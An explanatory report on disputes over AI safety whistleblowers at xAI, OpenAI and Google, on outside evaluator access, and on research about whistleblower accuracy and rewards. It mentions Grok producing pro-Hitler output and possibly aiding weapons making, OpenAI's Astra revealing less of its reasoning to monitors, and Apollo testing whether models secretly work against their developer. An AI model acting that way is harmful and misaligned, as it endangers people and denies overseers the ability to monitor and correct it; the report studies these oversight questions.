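Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built the platform the company used to collect training data. In December 2024 xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim alleges that he raised safety problems over the next nine months. He makes the allegation in a complaint that Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for him in a California court on 9 June 2026.

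| When | What Kim says he reported | Who he says received it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok, xAI's chatbot, might help people make bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks; he raised similar issues with Ba |
| Mid-2025 | Signs of bias in Grok | Ba |
| July 2025 | A need for stronger tests of biological risks | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
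| August 2025 | A written report on racial discrimination by Grok | The legal department, with a copy reaching Ba |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress on the safety project | Elon Musk |

On Monday 15 September, Ba allegedly took Kim to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call and fired him. Kim had planned to demonstrate his findings to the company's leaders around that time.

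The timing helps him, and he also relies on section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which since 2024 has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. xAI can rebut that presumption with a legitimate reason. Ba's alleged explanation is harder to interpret, since a manager who says a project is not working out might mean that he dislikes its findings or that the work is poor. Ba's messages from the previous week would probably show which he meant.

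Hendrycks is an important witness. Kim says Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and reported that Ba kept changing his reason. If Hendrycks testifies to that, jurors could infer from the changes that Ba was hiding the real reason. But Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim its president about a week before Kim sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Because the two men now work together, xAI's lawyers will probably question Hendrycks's independence.

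Kim may have more trouble showing that he made protected disclosures. A complaint that a safety team is too small is not a report of a suspected legal violation. He cites a federal law against distributing instructions for weapons, but that law applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient plans a violent crime, and a chatbot's developer seldom knows that about any particular user. He also cites a California provision that nobody "should be" discriminated against in the design or use of AI, but it reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a company can break.

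His consumer protection argument looks stronger. He says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased. He has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe this and that his reports disclosed it, but not that it was true, so the wording of his August report could matter a great deal. xAI cannot defend itself by saying that Ba already knew about the problems, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that the law also protects a report to someone who already knows.

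By then, some public evidence supported one of Kim's warnings. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code, while Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to overcome a possible bias in the model. The episode makes his concern about Grok look reasonable, but it has little bearing on why Ba dismissed him.

Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. Both motives could be real without defeating a retaliation claim, since the report need only have contributed to the dismissal. xAI could hardly cite preventing the equity from vesting as a legitimate reason for dismissing him.

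Kim's complaint is fairly favorable to Musk. Kim says Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions, although Musk did not answer when Kim asked for his job back. Musk's support for testing wouldn't protect the company, because an employer is responsible for a manager who retaliates on its behalf.

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI, three days before SpaceX began trading on the stock market. No deadline forced him to sue that week. A lawsuit just before a record share sale attracts attention and may encourage a settlement. It also let investors read his allegations before they bought shares. The timing is not evidence for or against the allegations. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

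### The allegation about European testing

Kim's most direct allegation of deceiving a government takes up one short paragraph of the complaint. Around August 2025, he says, Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that EU law required, and Musk "ultimately had to intervene". Kim does not explain how he knows this. Because he does not list it among the problems he reported, a jury could decide his whole case without deciding whether the allegation is true.

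The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. All of them had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers had two more years to comply for models already on the market, but xAI released its Grok coding model in late August, so the extension did not cover it. The Act also required xAI to test the model, but only if it posed systemic risk.

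xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes how to do this testing. The code lets developers skip some outside evaluation of a model if they can show it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Someone could abuse that exemption by describing a new model as less capable than it was. Kim does not say whether Ba did this.

xAI's training logs would show whether the model used enough computing power for the Act to presume systemic risk. Investigators could compare its description of the model with the test results and the date of its European release. Messages between Ba and Musk might show when Musk stepped in. If he did so before anyone outside the company received the description, Ba may have tried to mislead European officials without succeeding. The European Commission could not yet fine developers under these rules in any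 case, because that power began in August 2026.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

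The dispute began on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI started looking for whoever had leaked the information. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

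OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything they had described, and denied punishing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers call these reasons a pretext, and gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that they published on 8 October.

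They deny being the source for The Information. They say the article hurt their efforts to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had proposed a similar agreement, of passing the secret on. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The denials are consistent, but everyone making them would have a reason to deny a leak. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of talking to The Information, so it could have evidence that they mishandled information even if somebody else was the source.

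Much of the dispute about outside contacts concerns Greenblatt's two roles. He was chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had also hired him to help analyse logs of the attack. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposed agreement and that he removed company secrets before sharing a draft. Korbak's job might have included messaging Greenblatt about the attack but not about Astra's design. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by showing what it had authorised Korbak and Balesni to discuss.

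*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered questions for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ) reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. By that account, the METR work could have been one of several reasons.

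OpenAI's security staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited this when dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they are common among people who handle secrets. But the deletion also destroyed what might have been the best evidence, so the researchers can no longer prove that the messages were innocent, and OpenAI may not be able to prove that they contained secrets.

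Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it must object to something she did with it, which it has not described. Most of her account could be checked against IT requests and email logs. But the logs might show frequent access even if she never looked for the executive's messages, because her phone combined the two inboxes.

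The law may give the three little protection for their outside contacts. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. Bullock did not know at the time what the three had shared, and he declined to judge whether OpenAI had treated them fairly.

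The researchers might have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes it dismissed him because of those warnings. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. To use SB 53, the researchers would have to show that their warnings described a specific and substantial danger and contributed to the dismissals. None of them appears to have sued.

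Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not simply purge its critics. The researchers themselves say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter calling for tools to slow down AI research, and OpenAI has not dismissed all of them. But these three were unusually active, and few of the other signatories worked so closely with outside investigators. The other employees whom OpenAI's security staff questioned would be a better comparison. If any of them used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.

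### The promise about outside evaluators

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. On 12 September Altman had promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The researchers were therefore wrong to fear that OpenAI might drop METR, but the access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive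 conversation. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives more detail on the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

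That omission limits how outsiders can test former employees' allegations. An evaluator who could read Slack might have found out whether staff had noticed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, a question also at issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Under the present terms, an employee might need the company's approval before telling an evaluator about such signs.

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni says outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. If so, the company was already resisting broad access before the dismissals and did not need the dismissals as an excuse. Any instructions Altman gave OpenAI's negotiators would show whether he had tried to keep his promise.

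According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it says the evaluations support its promises under that accord. The four agreements might satisfy this commitment to the government and still fall short of what Altman told the public.

OpenAI has good reason to limit access, because a leaked design could help a competitor. Anthropic, which promised METR "employee-like access" to its systems, also withholds model architectures. But protecting designs does not explain every restriction, since staff can discuss a missed warning without revealing how a model works.

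### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked for a promise that it would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November.

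The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" but had not investigated the case themselves. Soon after the dismissals became public, and before the researchers had given their account, Casar had said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers.

Another part of the letter bears more directly on whether OpenAI was open with Congress. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast to release the models on time. The lawmakers said OpenAI had left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar. Casar had already called that reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for, according to his office.

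Whether OpenAI misled the lawmakers depends on what they asked, what it told them about its monitoring, and whether the people who wrote the reply knew about the warnings. Emails between those employees and the executives could establish much of this.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the October letter. Casar and his colleagues could not compel one while their party was in the minority. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the report of OpenAI's internal investigation and ask its security staff to testify.

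### Two other dismissals

A former Google DeepMind engineer is bringing a similar dispute in Britain. He handed out flyers at the company's London offices accusing Google of providing military AI to "forces committing genocide", and emailed colleagues about Google's decision to drop its promise not to build weapons. He says he lost his job in September 2025 after meetings with a manager. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies, and a spokesperson said his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" (Booth, 2026, *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested*).

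An employment tribunal may first have to decide whether Google dismissed him. If Google did, his whistleblowing claim is harder to prove than Kim's in one respect, because British law requires the disclosure to be the main reason for the dismissal, while California law requires only that it contributed. He must also show that a flyer for colleagues counts as a protected disclosure. He also says Google discriminated against him for his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. British equality law can protect a philosophical belief whether or not the person has revealed any wrongdoing. He could win on that ground without the tribunal deciding what Israel's army did with Google's technology.

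OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 The Information reported that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, though it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's technology, and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

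OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He describes that document as harmless brainstorming and says the company told him it would only have warned him about it if not for the security memo. If that is accurate, OpenAI admitted that his report to the board had led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that he had seen no denial.

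Even that admission might not have won Aschenbrenner a case under section 1102.5, because weak security, though dangerous, is not necessarily illegal. SB 53 had not yet been passed. He could have been right about both the spies and the reason he lost his job and still had no claim under either law.

### When a company gives few details

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. An honest employer might do that to protect former staff from embarrassment or to avoid a libel suit, and in this case describing the misconduct might also reveal confidential information. A company with a weak case would say the same thing, so outsiders can infer very little from OpenAI's public silence.

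OpenAI's agreement with the researchers' recommendations is not much more informative. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have expressed strong support for them whether or not it meant it. He also noted that Aschenbrenner's specific explanation for his dismissal had made OpenAI look worse. A company that learned from that experience might say less about the next dismissal, even if it had a better reason for it.

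The researchers allege that OpenAI gave them nothing in writing, which is harder to explain. They already knew the secrets involved, so confidentiality was not much of an obstacle. But employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise employers to write as little as possible. State law generally allows former employees to inspect their personnel files, so the researchers could ask to see theirs, although the files might not include everything from the leak investigation.

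Courts often treat a changing explanation as evidence that the original one was false. OpenAI's account has expanded since 1 October, from mishandled information to a "pattern of misconduct" and a breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned. These descriptions don't contradict one another, so they are weaker evidence than the shifting reasons Kim attributes to Ba. They are also too vague for outsiders to disprove.

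OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake. The Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging the company's meetings, so its security staff had reason to be nervous. Balesni said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If OpenAI wrongly believed the three had leaked its secrets, and their warnings played no part in the decision, it treated them unfairly but did not retaliate.

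The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outside investigators while Korbak was working with them, and they have asked the company to state clearly what employees may do. OpenAI's policies from August, with the dates of any later changes, would help show whether he broke an existing rule or the company wrote it afterwards.

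## What research shows about the accuracy of whistleblowers

Nobody appears to have measured how often insiders' reports about AI companies prove right, which could help readers choose between OpenAI's account of its dismissals and the three researchers' account. Researchers studying whistleblowers in other industries have mostly started with wrongdoing that had already been exposed, then looked back at who reported it. Such studies can show who speaks up and what they lose by doing so, but not how many other reports were wrong.

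### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) aims to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, they read interviews and news reports for about 90 minutes to three hours and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

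The study gives a range wherever its sources left some cases unclear. For example, it found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the higher one includes all the unclear ones. Between 20% and 30% were unjustly dismissed, and about half damaged their careers. Four received death threats.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually took it to someone outside.

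At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive. People like to describe themselves as principled, so the researchers compared several accounts of each case and considered colleagues who had stayed silent. Even so, a stranger's motives are hard to judge from press interviews.

At least a third of the whistleblowers also seemed to have a grudge, which is relevant when a company calls a former employee bitter. Everyone in the sample had made a successful report, so at least ten people with apparent grudges had exposed something real. Because the sample includes no failed reports, it can't show whether people with grudges are wrong more often than others.

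Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker think the share who seek anonymity is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous.

The same problem makes it impossible to estimate the share of false reports from such a sample. Suppose insiders make 1,000 reports, half of them wrong, and a campaign group lists the 30 most important revelations. Nearly all of those 30 will be true, because a mistaken report seldom leads to a famous scandal. The list would look much the same if 90% of the reports had been wrong.

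A smaller collection of AI and technology cases has the same limitation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, found that the company made some change in all six cases where the whistleblower's name was public. But people are more likely to hear about a case that led to a change, and a company may change a policy without having done anything wrong.

Beri and Baker made ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They want governments to pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and to set penalties high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable. They would ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. They say the office should accept anonymous tips, have enough staff to process them and guard its records against hackers. It should also publicise itself, earn the trust of potential whistleblowers and advise people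 who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Most of these proposals would bring in more reports without making them more accurate. The advice service might do both, since an engineer could correct a misunderstanding before she accused anyone. It is also uncertain how well such an office would work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, listed whistleblower programmes among six ways to check that countries follow AI rules, but called their effectiveness unclear.

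### Frauds that employees exposed

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), the best-known study of the subject, began with 2,171 class actions that investors had filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped those that judges had dismissed, those that had settled for less than $3 million and a few other groups. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed the problem.

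Employees brought the fraud to light in 17% of the cases. The media and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Dyck and colleagues counted only whoever started the chain of events, so they credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal and not to Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called its whistleblower. Employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, in which case 17% is too low.

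The 17% is the share of frauds that employees exposed, about 37 cases. It doesn't measure how often their reports are accurate, because employees might have made 40 reports or 4,000 to expose those frauds.

Dyck and colleagues also acknowledge that the 216 cases are, strictly speaking, alleged frauds. Every case that concluded settled before a verdict, partly because directors' insurance doesn't pay if a court finds fraud. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing, and some may have been grossly negligent or mistaken rather than fraudulent.

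In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Among those who did, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly, though the companies may well have given other reasons.

Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, studied whether a whistleblower's involvement makes a difference once officials have decided to act. They examined 1,133 cases that the SEC and the Justice Department had brought between 1978 and 2012, including 145 in which at least one whistleblower had complained. After allowing for company size, the seriousness of the violation and other factors, they found that when a whistleblower was involved, companies paid about $77 million more and employees who went to prison received sentences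 about 22 months longer.

The published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018), covers cases since 2002. It draws partly on 934 employee complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. Cases involving whistleblowers again had higher penalties and longer sentences, and regulators opened proceedings in them sooner.

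Insiders may have supplied evidence that officials would otherwise have missed. They may also have been more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway, and statistical controls can only partly rule that out. Call and colleagues examined only cases that led to enforcement action, so their results can't show how many complaints were true.

### Complaints that fail

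To find out how often reports are right, researchers would need to follow all of them, including those that came to nothing. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) came closest to this. It analysed nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed American companies.

Of the reports, 54.9% were about personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and 15.7% were about business integrity, which includes bribery, conflicts of interest and falsified records. Only 0.7% were about accounting or finance, the category closest to an allegation that a company misled its investors.

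Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer serious lawsuits. NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which summarises an earlier draft of this research, put the difference over three years at 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements. NAVEX sells reporting systems and supplied the data, so it had an interest in the result. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Either explanation could be true without most of the reports being accurate.

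NAVEX's annual benchmarking data show that in recent years the typical client has confirmed a little over 40% of the reports it investigated. But the companies were judging complaints about themselves, and most had nothing to do with fraud. A company may also fail to confirm a true report because the only evidence is one person's word against another's.

Official decisions are more independent, but they usually don't determine whether a whistleblower's allegations were accurate. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley, employees won only 3.6% of their retaliation complaints at OSHA and 6.5% of their appeals. These figures don't show that the other employees invented their accounts, because OSHA was ruling on retaliation, not on what they had reported. Many lost because the law did not cover their employer or because they had complained too late.

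False Claims Act suits are just as hard to interpret. The Justice Department has historically joined roughly a fifth to a quarter of those that whistleblowers file. It may decline a suit because the evidence is weak, the sum is small, or its lawyers are busy. The government can also end a suit partly for reasons of policy, as happened in Brook Jackson's case against Ventavia.

A settlement is weak evidence of whether an allegation is true. Most settlements include no admission of wrongdoing. A company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial even if it did nothing wrong, and an employee with a strong case may accept a small sum because she needs the money now.

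Officials sometimes ignore accurate tips. Harry Markopolos first told the SEC in May 2000 about Bernard Madoff, who was running an enormous Ponzi scheme. Call and colleagues noted that Markopolos says he reported his concerns five times and that nobody listened until it was far too late. Until Madoff's arrest in 2008, anyone counting successful tips would have classed his as failures.

### Do AI companies' staff trust their reporting channels?

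An internal channel can correct mistaken reports and confirm accurate ones only if employees use it, and the limited evidence from AI companies suggests that many would not. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz described AIWI's survey of staff at leading developers. He said that most respondents did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it.

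About half also doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Such doubts may prevent some false alarms, but they may also silence careful people who are right, while more confident colleagues speak up whether or not they are right.

Labenz gave these percentages without saying how many people answered. If ten people answered and none trusted regulators, the true share of staff who trust them could plausibly be as high as 26%. If 100 answered and none did, it would probably be no more than 3%. These estimates hold only if AIWI surveyed a random sample, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions may be unusually worried. Labenz supports the group and has donated to it.

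AIWI also interviewed current and former staff. Its *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their policies, reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's system, but gives no figures. One person expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation such as dismissal.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a more careful survey, now under way, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants don't have to name their employer, so the survey includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to help screen out impostors. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one yet. Participants will still be volunteers, and the most frightened employees may not take part.

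Other researchers have rated the policies themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, with 10 as the top mark on individual items. The ratings do not show whether employees trust the policies or whether managers follow them. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, but reports go through its legal team, which also defends the company, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

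In late 2025, when Anthropic was about to release its own whistleblowing policy, Transformer noted that OpenAI had not committed to publishing how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI found no major AI company that published such figures. They would come closest to measuring how accurate AI employees' reports are, although each company would be judging reports about itself.

### How much a second account adds

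A reader can work out how much an account should change her mind even without a measured accuracy rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that AI companies hold 1,000 funding rounds and misstate something important to investors in 200 of them. Before anyone speaks up, the chance that a particular round involved a misstatement is 20%.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 funding rounds involved a misstatement, and that an employee alleges one in 60% of those rounds and in 20% of the other 800, perhaps because she misread a document. That gives 120 correct allegations and 160 mistaken ones. An allegation therefore raises the probability of a misstatement from 20% to about 43%, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

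| What people have heard | Rounds with a misstatement | Rounds without one | Chance of a misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One account | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Two independent accounts | 72 | 32 | 69% |
| One account and a repetition of it | 120 | 160 | 43% |

A second employee with her own knowledge of the round narrows the cases again by the same proportions. If she only repeats what the first one told her, the probability stays at 43%, because she would say the same thing whether or not it was true. The four people who described the superalignment team's computing power to The New Yorker may likewise have been repeating one person's account.

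Two people can also make the same mistake without talking to each other, for example if both relied on the same faulty spreadsheet. Many real accounts overlap only in part. If the second employee's account were one and a half times as likely when the misstatement had happened as when it had not, it would raise the probability of a misstatement from 43% to about 53%.

The starting figure matters just as much. If only 5% of funding rounds involved a misstatement, two independent accounts would raise the probability to about 32%. People who disagree about an allegation may trust the witnesses equally but differ on how often they think AI companies deceive investors.

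A company's bare denial should hardly change the probability that an allegation is true, but a document the company could produce only if the allegation were false should greatly lower it.

Nobody has measured the 60% or the 20% for AI companies. The 20% is especially hard to measure because it depends on how often employees accuse companies that have done nothing wrong. It can't be estimated from either study, because Dyck and colleagues removed dismissed cases from their sample, and Beri and Baker chose their cases from lists of successes.

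### Should governments pay whistleblowers?

The SEC and the False Claims Act reward successful whistleblowers with a share of the money recovered. The strongest evidence that these rewards bring people forward comes from health care, where the government pays for much of the treatment and employees can therefore often sue under the Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of health care frauds, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other differences between industries. The employees in their sample who won such suits collected $46.7 million on average.

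AI staff may need a large reward because they have a lot to lose. Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic equity by resigning when he did, though he had not accused the company of a crime. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalties than the SEC offers, unless the penalties are so large that the usual share would make up for a lost career.

A reward also tempts people to report things that aren't true. This makes reports less reliable if false reports increase by a larger proportion than true ones. In the invented example, suppose a reward raises the share of misstatements that employees report from 60% to 90%, and the share of innocent rounds they report from 20% to 30%. Employees then expose 60 more misstatements and wrongly accuse 80 more companies, and 43% of reports are still right. If the share of innocent rounds reported rose to 45% instead, only a third of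 reports would be right.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) concluded in an early draft of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had increased detection without increasing frivolous suits. The finding is encouraging, but it predates software that can draft a complaint in minutes, which could make frivolous suits more common.

Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers increasingly use AI to search public data for possible False Claims Act cases. Experts told Law360 that this had led to a large number of new complaints and exposed more companies to potentially false allegations. These whistleblowers need not have worked for the companies they accuse. A clinic's unusual bills, for example, might be due to fraud or unusually sick patients, and a nurse who worked there would be much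 more likely to know which.

When complaints are cheaper to prepare, people have more incentive to file ones that will probably fail. A complaint with a one-in-1,000 chance of earning $2 million is worth $2,000 on average. If it costs $20,000 to prepare, it isn't worth filing. If AI cuts the cost to $200, it makes sense to file hundreds, although almost all of them will fail.

Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed, because companies would have less reason to obey the law only if they expected to be punished whether or not they obeyed it. But false tips still take staff time to read. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. In 2025, two people sent nearly half of all tips. A true report about an AI developer could sit unread behind thousands of worthless ones.

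Another worry is that payment will deter people who would have acted on principle. Beri and Baker say experiments on this question have produced conflicting results. Their own sample can't settle the question, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

Rewards would also do little to encourage some of the most serious warnings about AI. They come out of penalties, so an employee would earn nothing for reporting a dangerous but lawful model, though reporting inflated revenue might make them rich. To hear about such dangers, a government would have to pay for useful information even when nobody has broken the law, or rely on protection from retaliation. It could also give larger rewards to people with first-hand knowledge, which would favour employees over outsiders searching public data.
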